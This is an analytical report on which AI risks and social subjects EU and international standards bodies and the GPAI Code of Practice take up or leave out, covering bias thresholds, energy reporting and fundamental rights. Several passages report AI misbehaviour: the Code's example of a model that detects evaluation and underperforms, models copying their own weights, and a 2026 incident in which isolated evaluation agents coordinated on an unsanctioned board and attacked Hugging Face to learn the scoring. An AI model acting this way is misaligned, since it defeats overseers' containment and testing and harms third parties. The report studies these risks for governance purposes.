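Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, wanted a shorter list. In its *EU AI Act* (2025), the company accepted cyberattacks as a concrete risk that developers could measure, but suggested making the other three optional, at least until the Code's next review. It described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It also worried that large companies could produce some sort of evidence on such risks, while small developers of open models would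 have no agreed scientific method to follow.

The drafters kept all four risks but made a partial concession to the rights groups. The third draft gave non-discrimination and privacy as examples of risks for "potential consideration". The final Code requires signatories to draw on these examples when they list further risks their model might pose. But a risk still has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities to count as systemic, and CDT's main objection was to this requirement.

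Companies lobbied hard during this period. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* reported an "intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants" when the Commission missed its original publication date of 2 May 2025. In The Star's *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* (2025), Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory summed up the industry's approach as "Delay. Pause. Deregulate." Neither report links the lobbying specifically to the removal of discrimination.

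### What the Code adds on deception and weights

The Code is much more specific on two of the five subjects than any of the standards projects. Its third draft defined deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and gave the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. The final text names deception as a possible source of loss of control and requires companies to consider a model's ability to detect when it is being evaluated.

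The third draft asked companies to protect model weights to at least the third of five security levels devised by RAND, a US research organisation. This meant keeping out well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The final Code describes such attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It also includes AI models among possible insider threats, because a model might copy its own weights out of secure storage.

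The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026 after its citation in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A company that sells recruitment software can therefore rely on a standard for part of its obligations, while a company that provides one of the world's most capable models can't.

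### Which findings fit the five subjects?

| Subject | SC 42 | JTC 21 | IEEE and NIST | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Draft guidance on human oversight | Draft requirements on oversight of high-risk systems | IEEE standard on fail-safe design | Postponed at SC 42; handled by the Code in Europe |
| Deception | Nothing by title | Nothing by title | Nothing by title in the IEEE's 7000 series | No known proposal at SC 42; handled by the Code in Europe |
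| Biological and chemical weapons | Broader drafts may mention it | Nothing by title | NIST guidance and tests | Handled by another body |
| Cyberattack capability | Broader drafts may mention it | Nothing by title | NIST guidance and tests, now led by the NSA | Handled by another body |
| Security of weights | Nothing by title | Draft cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems | NIST guidance | Handled by another body |

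Calling loss of control "postponed" at SC 42 is generous, since the only evidence is one vague entry about AGI in a planning list. "No known proposal" may also be wrong for deception, because a mirror committee could have rejected the idea. The theft of model weights would fit better with the ISO and IEC subcommittee for information security than with SC 42, so its absence from SC 42's list is little evidence that it was kept off the agenda.

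All five subjects, as they apply to general-purpose models, are also outside JTC 21's mandate. There is no good evidence that anybody drew up the mandate to keep out a known demand, and the Code covers all five, so the mandate itself is not evidence of a nondecision.

The pause on new proposals, however, is a nondecision for any that concern the five subjects, because it largely prevents JTC 21 from taking up those subjects on its own initiative. If the Dutch standards body wanted a European standard on testing general-purpose models for deception, for example, its proposal would have to wait while JTC 21 finishes the requested standards.

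### Why has the Commission not requested standards?

General-purpose models were missing from the 2023 request because it came before legislators had finished the rules on them. Timing does not explain why they were still missing in June 2025, when those rules had been law for almost a year.

By then the Commission seems to have deliberately chosen to try out the Code first. In November 2025 MLex warned that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission does not appear to have changed its mind since. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report that explains how companies should divide responsibility for managing systemic risk and includes a detailed checklist. A standard would normally supply this kind of detail, but the Commission is adding it to the Code through guidance.

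Speed is the best argument for the choice. The drafters took about eight months to get from the first draft to the final Code. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even the Commission's proposed reform would cut this only to four years, and developers could release several generations of models in that time. The third draft also recommended reviewing the Code every two years and allowing emergency updates, which would be difficult for a committee that has to ballot national bodies.

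Methods for measuring these risks are also immature. Hugging Face cited a study of biological risks that found researchers still needed rigorous ways to judge how future models might increase them. The third draft gave an example of a company needing security at RAND's fourth level, then noted that such measures did not exist yet. A code can handle this by telling companies to follow the state of the art, whatever that turns out to be, but an auditor checking a product against a standard needs more definite requirements.

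But the Commission requested standards on high-risk systems despite immaturity. Adam Leon Smith, who blogs about AI standards, points out that it asked for standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art". Those standards have been late, which may have made officials more cautious about requesting them for general-purpose models. So immature measurement is a good reason to expect a standard to take years, but it doesn't prove that nobody could start one.

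A shortage of experts supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, JTC 21's working group on datasets was still asking for more contributions to a standard the Commission had requested two and a half years earlier. An eleventh subject would have drawn on the same people. But the Code attracted specialists in dangerous capabilities, so the expertise existed, though those specialists may not have been willing to spend years on a standards committee.

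Industry resistance is the least convincing explanation for these risks. The four that stayed on the mandatory list are the ones that the largest AI companies already discussed in their own safety policies. The drafters removed discrimination from the list. The clearest opposition to the other risks came from Hugging Face, which argued on behalf of small developers. Companies may have had more success with the details. The second draft called for companies to define risk levels on a comparable scale where possible, and to publish their safety frameworks with any necessary redactions. The third draft dropped the common scale and required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or reducing risks. The drafters gave legal and practical reasons for both changes, and these may be the real reasons.

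Late arrival best explains the omission in 2023, and a deliberate preference for a faster instrument best explains it since then. That preference was reasonable because methods were immature and experts were scarce. But it left experts appointed by the Commission to draw up the list of risks without a vote by any national standards body.

### What safety organisations achieved

Few organisations concerned with the most dangerous AI risks take a visible part in European standardisation. SaferAI, which works on managing such risks, attended JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting as part of national delegations. ForHumanity, a non-profit that develops audit criteria for AI, also attended, as did groups concerned with equality and children's rights. ETUC's newsletters record their attendance but not what they proposed. Working documents are confidential, so it is hard to trace any clause in a draft to a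 safety organisation.

JTC 21's planned checklist of AI risks, the likely successor to the postponed risk catalogue, is probably the most promising project for covering the risks of the most capable models. Because it would list specific risks, deception and the theft of model weights could be added with little drafting. However, the checklist would be a technical report, so it would not oblige companies to act on either risk.

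People concerned about safety had far more influence over the Code. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned publicly about losing control of AI, chaired one of the working groups on systemic risk. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was vice-chair of another. They helped write the drafts that everyone else commented on.

Corporate Europe Observatory's concern about company employees who edit standards also applies here. A critic of the Code could fairly ask whether its drafters gave too much weight to the risks they had spent their careers on. However, outsiders can judge the Code much more easily than a JTC 21 standard, because its drafters signed their names, published successive drafts and explained the main changes in each one.

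### Did the Hugging Face break-in lead to new standards?

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had compared loss of control to science fiction sixteen months earlier. The evaluator METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

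The incident involved both a model that could carry out cyberattacks and a failure to contain it. For a time, it also came close to what the Code defines as loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Hugging Face was right that cyberattacks were the easiest of the four risks to describe concretely, but its suggestion to make loss of control optional looks much weaker now.

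Even a quick response from SC 42 would have taken months. If a national body had submitted a proposal on containing agents at the start of August, the review and ballot could have lasted until early November, or until October if the chair had shortened the ballot. Drafting would have begun only after that. At JTC 21, the pause would probably have prevented work on the same proposal from starting, unless the committee could fit it into one of the requested standards.

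Some projects on agents were already under way before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they don't count as a response to it. ETUC reported that SC 42 had planned to add terms for agentic AI to two of its basic standards by October 2025, and NIST's initiative on agents also began before the break-in. NIST's November draft on attacks came afterwards, but it updates an earlier edition and covers attacks on AI systems, not attacks by AI agents like the one at Hugging Face.

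It is therefore unclear whether the break-in has led to any new standards project on containing agents. The resolutions of SC 42's meetings since July would be the best place to check. Proposals take a long time to prepare, so a project that appears there in 2027 could still be a response to the break-in.

Regulators moved sooner. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models ("EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports", The Next Web, October 2026). Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already called for pacing the most advanced models ("Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models", Euronews, September 2026), though other events may have prompted that call.

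The Next Web also reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the law's reach. If they are right, a harmonised standard could not cover the containment of agents during tests before release. Only legislators could bring the subject within JTC 21's mandate, so a proposer would do better to start at SC 42 or the IEEE.

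## Were fundamental rights, working life and the environment kept off?

Several of JTC 21's projects concern people's rights and one concerns the environment, though none has deception or the theft of model weights in its title. A subject can be on the agenda and still have little effect if the committee puts it in guidance, defines it narrowly or leaves the important judgement to the company that sells the system. The table lists the projects closest to these subjects. Entries for projects outside the Commission's request come from ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, which described them as work in progress.

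| Subject | JTC 21 project | Requested? | What limits its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to rights | prEN 18228, on risk management | Yes | The provider decides which remaining risks are acceptable |
| Discrimination | prEN 18283, on bias | Yes, as part of the work on datasets | Its description refers to bias that providers and users do not want |
| Effects on rights in use | Impact assessment in the context of EU fundamental rights | No | It cannot give a presumption of conformity |
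| Social concerns | Guidance for upskilling organisations on AI ethics and social concerns | No | It is guidance |
| Environment | Guidelines and metrics for the environmental impact of AI | No | It consists of guidelines |

### Rights in the request and in the risk standard

In its June 2025 request, the European Commission required the standards to help eliminate or minimise risks to the rights guaranteed by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on rights and data protection, and to report on how they had kept the standards consistent with EU law in both areas. Corporate Europe Observatory cites two academics, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys.

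The request covers only risks that "arise from the design and development" of a system in view of its intended purpose. Suppose an employer buys a tool for planning shifts and uses it to work out which employees might join a union. The harm comes from the employer's use, so a standard written for the provider may not deal with it. This limit puts many violations of rights outside the standard's scope, though it is reasonable not to hold a provider responsible for every misuse.

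Within those limits, the risk management standard leaves a lot to the provider. Article 9 of the Act allows a high-risk system onto the market if its remaining risks are "acceptable", a word that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has criticised as ambiguous. A standards committee can use decades of accident records to decide what risk is acceptable in machinery, but it has no comparable records for wrongly refused visas. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own conformity, so a company can decide that a risk to other people's rights is acceptable and certify its own product without an outside check before the sale.

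### Which bias counts?

In the United States, NIST dropped fairness from its agreement with outside researchers. JTC 21 kept bias on its programme, and the open question there is what the word covers. According to ETUC, prEN 18283 defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system.)

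A hypothetical recruitment tool receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications. The provider has designed it to mark down gaps in employment, and the employer approves. It shortlists 200 men and 120 women, mainly because more of the women have taken time off to look after children. The tool works as both companies intended, so on a literal reading this bias is not "unwanted". Under EU equality law, however, indirect discrimination depends on the effect of a rule. A neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. Article 10 of the AI Act likewise requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, whether or not anybody wanted them.

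The literal reading may be too harsh. The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and the description adds that it applies "in the context of the AI Act". Engineers also have a good reason to start from a specification. A system that estimates the risk of breast cancer ought to treat men and women differently, and a tester can't call a difference an error without knowing what the system is for. But this only justifies starting with what the provider wants, and the standard would still have to cover biases that the provider wants but the law forbids.

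The request contains two safeguards against a narrow definition. The standards on data must cover every element of Article 10, and if a harmonised standard covers a legal requirement only in part, this must be stated in its Annex Z. The Commission could therefore refuse to cite the bias standard, as it refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, or cite it but limit the presumption of conformity it gives.

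The standard was still a draft in July 2026 and had not been published by late October, so the drafters may have already replaced the wording or may still do so. Outsiders cannot see drafts from before the public enquiry, so the public enquiry text is the one to check.

### Thresholds or procedures

Corporate Europe Observatory asks how much bias a system may have, and at what threshold a dataset is representative enough. It points out that biased algorithms have led to thousands of people being falsely accused of benefit fraud in the Netherlands, Australia and the United Kingdom. The question of how much bias to allow is hard to answer with a single number. Suppose a tool flags benefit claims for investigation, and two groups each submit 100 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent in group A and 10 in group B. In both groups the tool catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags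 10 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Honest claims flagged | 8 of 80 | 9 of 90 |
| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 33% (8 of 24) | 53% (9 of 17) |

The tool has the same error rates in both groups. But most of the claims it flags in group B are honest, which is not true of group A. At these rates of fraud, the flags could be equally reliable only if the error rates differed between the groups. A committee that set a limit on one measure would be choosing between two ideas of equal treatment, and the better choice for benefit fraud might be wrong for marking exams.

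This is the best reason for standards that prescribe procedures without setting limits. But Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, acknowledged to the group that standards bodies tend to focus on a process, which "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that a company can carry out every prescribed step for detecting and addressing bias, comply with the law, "and then the harm may still be there".

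Natalia Giorgi of ETUC went further and asked, "how can you technically translate human rights into standards?" She also objected to leaving the task to private parties with a financial interest in the answer. Her objection applies to thresholds at least as much as to procedures. If a committee allowed a difference of 5 per cent between groups, it would be deciding how much discrimination the law tolerates. The Commission replied to Corporate Europe Observatory that the request requires an inclusive process and expertise in fundamental rights. These requirements may improve the committee's judgement, but they do not justify leaving the decision to a standards committee.

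A standard could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring providers to measure and record results separately for each group that equality law protects. Regulators and courts would then decide whether a difference was lawful, so the committee would not have to define an acceptable amount of discrimination. The provider also could not decide alone what to measure. This would fit the mandate, because the request already requires "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

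### What the rights organisations can achieve

Three organisations with an interest in these questions attended JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting in November 2025: the consumer body ANEC; the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online; and Equinet, the network of Europe's national equality bodies. What they argued there is not public because of the committee's confidentiality rules, but their interests are fairly clear.

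Equality bodies help people who have suffered discrimination, and some of these bodies will need companies' technical documentation to do so. If a provider has recorded only the bias it did not want, its documentation will contain little evidence of other bias. Equinet therefore has a practical reason to want a wide definition of bias in prEN 18283, whatever it has said in the meetings.

ANEC's public work has concentrated on vulnerable consumers. In December 2025 it held an open webinar on the subject with Malcolm Fisk, a professor of ageing who is also one of its experts in JTC 21. The draft risk management standard covers vulnerable people, but this may be because of the legislators rather than ANEC, since Article 9 requires providers to consider the effects on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups.

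The children's charity 5Rights has had a clearer success at the IEEE, which in 2021 published IEEE 2089, a framework for age-appropriate digital services based on the charity's principles. The standard is not specific to AI and has no special effect under the AI Act, but it supports Shrishak's observation that those who arrive with a written policy can frame the discussion.

It is harder to judge whether JTC 21 has gathered enough expertise on rights. ETUC reported that the inclusiveness group asked participants in its 2025 survey how familiar they were with fundamental rights, but ETUC's newsletter did not include the answers.

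### Impact assessment

JTC 21's project on impact assessment comes closest to covering what happens to people once an organisation starts using a system. Article 27 of the Act requires certain deployers to carry out the assessment, though Corporate Europe Observatory describes it as a duty of providers. The deployers covered are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

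The Commission's request covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, but not Article 27. JTC 21 may write a document on impact assessment, and a town hall may find it useful, but following it will not give the town hall a presumption of conformity. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission's AI Office to write a template questionnaire for these assessments, so deployers should get some official help.

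For fundamental rights, the finding is "outside the mandate" for the missing part, a binding standard on how systems affect people's rights in use. Nothing suggests that the Commission drew the boundary to keep out a demand it knew about. The European Parliament added the duty while amending the 2021 proposal, and the Commission reused its old list in 2025, as it did with general-purpose models.

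The definition of bias and the meaning of acceptable risk are both on the agenda. JTC 21's experts are settling them in the drafts, and anyone in a member country can contest the result at the public enquiry. A narrow definition would therefore be a bad, or at least debatable, decision rather than a nondecision.

### What did trade unions propose?

Work is one of the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Software that selects job applicants, allocates tasks or monitors employees can therefore count as high-risk, in which case it must meet the Act's main requirements. However, none of the ten subjects on which standards were requested deals specifically with work.

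Trade unions could have raised working life through ETUC, either in JTC 21 or at SC 42. ETUC's newsletter records no trade union proposal for a standard on the subject. The newsletter reports mainly on projects under way, but ETUC would have had strong reason to mention a proposal of its own. No such proposal is known, but that finding would change if a union produced a submission that a mirror committee had turned down.

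Unions may have decided that a standard was the wrong tool. Many of their concerns are about employers, while the requested standards are written for providers. For example, the Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That duty is in Article 26, which the request does not cover, so a harmonised standard could not have dealt with it even if ETUC had asked.

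A standard could also weaken a union's position. If a committee with a handful of union members agreed on how much monitoring was reasonable, employers could cite the standard in every later negotiation. Opponents of ISO's work on occupational safety had a similar worry about workers losing influence. Giorgi's description of standardisation as "market-driven, profit-led" is consistent with this worry, but does not prove that ETUC held back because of it. ETUC may also have held back for lack of money, since it receives the smallest of the four EU grants for taking part in standards work.

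The existing projects affect workers only indirectly. For a warehouse system that sets the speed at which people pick goods, a standard on accuracy would cover whether the system predicts that speed correctly. One on human oversight would cover whether a trained manager can intervene, but neither standard gives the pickers a say. The risk management standard is more helpful because the provider must consider risks to health, which include injuries from an excessive pace.

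ISO/IEC 42109, SC 42's document on human-machine teaming, collects use cases about how people and machines solve problems and complete tasks together. IEEE 7005 goes further by addressing how employers handle workers' data. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work restricts automated monitoring of platform workers, such as couriers, and requires human review of important decisions about them. Each of these covers only part of working life, so none would justify the finding "handled by another body" for the whole subject.

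### Energy, from the law to the requests

The demand for standards work on energy use is in the AI Act itself. Article 40(2) obliges the Commission to ask for it, but neither of the Commission's requests lists the subject. According to SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, the Commission issued the first request "in a rush", but that does not explain the omission from the second, in June 2025.

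In late 2024, Commission officials were still discussing AI's environmental impact, at an online event that Kroet covered in *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act*. Laura Jugel, a legal officer at the AI Office, said they were asking "the standard groups" to look for a comparable way to document energy use. Her colleague Kilian Gross added that once the Commission had a method, it could put that method into a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

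The following June, the Commission named environmental protection among the general aims of its request but did not ask for a document on energy. The Bundesnetzagentur nevertheless counts energy among the requested subjects. It may mean the informal approach that Jugel described, or it may have assumed that the Commission had already done what the Act requires. An informal approach is a poor substitute for a formal request, which national bodies vote to accept and which comes with a deadline and progress reports.

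The officials' defence was that energy use is difficult to measure. Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of AI policy, said that it came up while the Act was being negotiated, but "it was hardly possible to measure it". NIST's slides are consistent with her account, listing energy use as needing more scientific work before standardisation. This is a good reason not to set a limit on energy use, but a less convincing one for not requesting standards for reporting and documentation, because better records would improve measurement.

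JTC 21's own project on guidelines and metrics for environmental impact might eventually supply the method, but nobody would have to use it, because the project would produce only guidelines and is outside the request. The Act's other environmental provisions are also mild. The Bundesnetzagentur describes voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95, through which companies can commit to assessing and reducing their systems' environmental impact. The Act does impose a duty to report serious harm to the environment, but a model that simply uses a lot of electricity is unlikely to trigger it.

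### What the Code of Practice lets companies leave out

Providers of general-purpose models have a firmer obligation. They must document their models' known or estimated energy consumption, and if they don't know it, they can estimate it from the computing resources they used.

The Code of Practice implements this duty through a standard form, the *Model Documentation Form*. The Green Software Foundation, which promotes less energy-intensive software, reports that companies use the form to state the energy used in training and, where applicable, in running the model. But a company may claim an exemption if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider". The Code therefore sometimes lets a company with missing data give no figure, although the Act calls for an estimate.

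A rough estimate of training energy is often possible without the missing data. Suppose a company used 10²⁵ operations to train a model, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draw 0.7 kilowatts:

- 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours.
- 6.9 million chip-hours × 0.7 kilowatts = about 4,900 megawatt-hours.

If the company doesn't know how much energy the data centre uses for cooling and other equipment, it might assume that this adds 10 to 60 per cent, which gives a total of about 5,300 to 7,800 megawatt-hours. A regulator can learn far more from that range, wide as it is, than from a blank. A company that rents computing power without knowing which chips it is using has a better case for the exemption. So does one that has to estimate the energy used in running a model, which depends on how customers use it.

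Even a completed form is not made public. Under the Code, companies provide information meant for the AI Office or national authorities only when the AI Office asks for it and gives a legal basis and purpose. A customer therefore could not use the figures to choose the less wasteful of two models.

### Sergey Lagodinsky's complaint

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, criticised the exemption within weeks of the Code's publication. He called on the Commission to correct it when it assessed whether the Code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). That autumn he complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption broke the binding text of the law and made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI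 Act's energy disclosure application*).

The Commission had told him that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* explains. If so, nobody would expect it to reject the whole Code over one line about energy. But the Commission had more power than this suggests, because it had appointed the people who led the drafting, and Gross had already named a delegated act as another way to regulate energy data.

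Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. That would help only if the Commission corrected the form first, because the act would otherwise give official approval to the exemption as well.

Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 under case number 3162/2025/MIK (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). She asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code and how it would decide on an implementing act. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March.

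Anjinho closed the inquiry in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). This gives Lagodinsky's cause some support but doesn't change the form. A company that lacks the data can keep claiming the exemption until somebody changes the Code or the Commission adopts stricter rules.

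### The measurement study and the data centres

While the inquiry was open, the Commission consulted the industry on how to measure AI's energy use, as part of a study it had commissioned. The consultation ran until 15 May 2026 (MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026). It covered training and everyday use, and included questions about how easily companies could obtain the data they needed. The Commission also wanted answers from component and service suppliers (Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*). This was sensible because suppliers hold the information whose absence triggers the exemption. The results are meant to contribute to a measurement framework and possibly an energy and emissions label for AI.

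The Commission is also working on the energy use of data centres, which account for about 3 per cent of the EU's electricity demand, according to Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025). In October 2026 it proposed a common rating scheme for them and was consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). These measures could save a good deal of electricity, and an operator can meter a building more easily than a model. But two models in the same efficient data centre can use very different amounts of energy for the same task, and a rating for the building would not show the difference. It would therefore be too generous to find that what Article 40(2) requires is "handled by another body".

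"Postponed" fits better, because the subject could return through the study. The omission also meets the four-part test for a subject that was kept off. The law contains the demand, the subject could reach the standards bodies as requested work only through a request, and the Commission left it out in June 2025. For comparison, in 2023 the Commission had asked for standards on risk management and nine other subjects before the law required any of them. The omission is a nondecision for as long as it lasts, because national standards bodies never had the chance to vote on accepting requested work on energy. There is no sign that AI companies asked for the omission, and officials' trouble with measurement and their reluctance to reopen a late programme could explain it just as well.

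## When is it right to leave a subject out, and what would let more in?

The Commission's omission of energy is hard to defend because the AI Act required it to request standards work on the subject. Few omitted subjects have such a legal requirement, and committees often have good reasons to leave one out.

### The case for restraint

A standards committee that declines to settle a question of value, such as how closely an employer may watch its staff, may be respecting the limits of its authority. Elected bodies have a better claim to settle such questions, because voters can't remove the convenor of a working group. Hennessy and Mügge describe a dilemma for the EU, which has strong incentives to delegate detailed rules to private bodies but needs to keep control of those rules because they are politically charged.

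However, legislators have often already passed the question to standards bodies. If JTC 21 also declines to say which remaining risks are "acceptable" under the AI Act, the decision falls to the provider, which is also unelected. The argument is stronger against standards that set limits than against those that only require companies to measure and report.

A standard written too early can also lock in a poor method. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote guidance telling organisations to require mixed characters in passwords and to make people change them regularly. He had little data on how people choose passwords, but organisations around the world copied the advice. NIST did not withdraw it until 2017, when Burr told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of it. A test for dangerous AI abilities could go out of date much faster. An expiry date, like the one on ISO's publicly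 available specifications, reduces this risk.

Committees also have few experts, and splitting their time among many projects delays most of the standards. Suppose ten experts have four projects, each needing ten person-years of work. If they divide their time equally, all four standards appear at the end of the fourth year. If they take one project at a time, one standard appears at the end of each year, and the last is no later than it would have been otherwise.

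This assumes that experts can switch subjects and that new projects don't jump the queue. A specialist in measuring electricity use can't do much for a cybersecurity standard, so postponing work on energy may not speed up work on cybersecurity. And if a new urgent project goes to the front of the queue every year, the one at the back never starts. JTC 21 faces this risk because the Commission now has to request further work on how to comply with the AI Act and other product laws together.

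Finally, a weak harmonised standard can be worse than none. Without one, an inspector compares a product directly with the law. If the Commission cited a bias standard that tested only a recruitment tool's average accuracy, a tool that worked badly for older applicants could pass, and its provider would have a presumption of conformity that the inspector had to overcome. This is a strong reason not to cite a weak standard, but a poor reason not to work on the subject, because the Commission can refuse or restrict the citation. Inspectors also need something to measure against, since a small authority that has to work out for itself what the law requires may never challenge anyone.

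### Who gains from an omission?

Leaving a subject out is a choice that benefits some people more than others. Without an agreed way to report energy use, the maker of a wasteful model benefits because a more efficient competitor can't give buyers a figure they will trust. Where a legal duty applies but no standard explains it, a company with a large legal department copes more easily than a small company. Where there is neither a standard nor a legal duty, the people harmed bear the consequences.

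Leaving a subject out sometimes benefits the less powerful. When ISO refused to standardise safety management at work, it left the subject with the ILO, where workers had a guaranteed say. A committee can't claim to be neutral just because it has taken no position, but critics need evidence before concluding that its silence benefits industry.

### Military AI as an open exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems that organisations sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its recitals, this is because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. If a company later sells a military image-recognition system to a police force, the Act applies to the police's use of it.

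Rights groups campaigned against the national security part of the exclusion while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the Act. They lost, but their demand reached the people who could decide, so this was a refusal rather than a nondecision. The exclusion doesn't imply that military systems are safe, and it doesn't bind SC 42, whose scope has no similar limit.

### Telling priorities from suppression

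The military exclusion has four features that would help to distinguish legitimate prioritising from suppression in other cases: published reasons, a named decision-maker, a review date and a route of appeal. Outsiders can check a published reason, such as a claim that the science is immature, and can question a named decision-maker. A review date stops a postponement from becoming permanent unnoticed. An appeal lets someone other than the original decision-maker consider the subject.

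| Exclusion | Published reasons | Decision-maker | Review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military systems, from the AI Act | Yes, in the recitals | Parliament and Council | General review of the Act due in 2029 | New legislation |
| Discrimination, from the Code's mandatory list | Yes, with the drafts | Chairs appointed by the Commission | Drafters recommended one every two years | Comments on later drafts |
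| New proposals, during JTC 21's pause | Given to the committee | Technical board of CEN and CENELEC | No date, but a condition for ending it | Open to national standards bodies |
| Energy, from the June 2025 request | No | Commission | Request expires in February 2027 | Court action by a member state or Parliament |
| Public reports, by NIST's testing centre | No | Unnamed officials | No date announced | No formal route; Congress can apply pressure |

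ISO and IEC have long let a participating member appeal against a committee's inaction as well as its actions, including on grounds of safety, health or the environment. A charity can't appeal itself, but it could ask a sympathetic national body to do so.

In the EU, a member state or the Parliament can take the Commission to court for failing to act. Sweden sued in 2014, after the Commission missed a legal deadline for criteria on hormone-disrupting chemicals, and won in 2015. A case about energy would be harder because Article 40(2) requires the Commission to issue its requests "without undue delay" but sets no date.

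A body can meet all four conditions and still make a bad choice. A busy committee also could not apply them to every idea mentioned in a meeting. It would be more reasonable to require them for every written proposal submitted.

### Which remedy opens which gate?

| Remedy | Where it would help | Where it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing agendas and refused proposals | Mirror committees and early screening | Finding people to draft |
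| Funding experts | SC 42's five-country rule, and drafting | The Commission's list of subjects |
| Proposal rights for societal bodies | Getting past a mirror committee | Drafting, unless money comes too |
| Votes for societal bodies | Close ballots | Early screening |
| Broader or separate requests | The Commission's list and JTC 21's pause | SC 42 and the IEEE |
| Common specifications | A committee that refuses, delays or writes a weak standard | Subjects the Commission has never requested |

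The easiest change would be to publish refused proposals. Under a World Trade Organization code, standards bodies already publish their work programmes every six months, but these list only the projects that were accepted. A committee could add each proposal it turned down, with the reason. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic standards, goes much further and puts its drafts, minutes and mailing lists online. Anyone can trace an idea that failed there, yet employees of large technology companies still do much of the work. Publication shows how proposals are excluded, but people still need time and money to take part.

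Publishing the list could also push awkward conversations into private calls, and a company might not propose a standard if its competitors could see the plan. Releasing the list after six months would mostly solve the problem with competitors. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to seek more transparency from the standards bodies.

Funding would help most at SC 42, where a subject can win its ballot and still fail for lack of experts. Suppose a part-time expert costs €30,000 a year in time and travel. Five experts for three years would cost €450,000, which is more than ETUC's annual EU grant for standards work but only a small addition to what the EU spends on the four organisations it funds. ANEC's nine-member task force shows that a modest grant can bring new people in, but it hasn't yet shown that they change what committees take up.

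Besides a lack of money, one of the biggest barriers to participation is a lack of awareness and knowledge of the system, according to CEN and CENELEC (2025). CEN has joined a European project to improve university teaching on standards. Funders also gain influence over which subjects get attention. A grant that covers only the standards the Commission has requested would bring more people to work on those standards, but not on other subjects.

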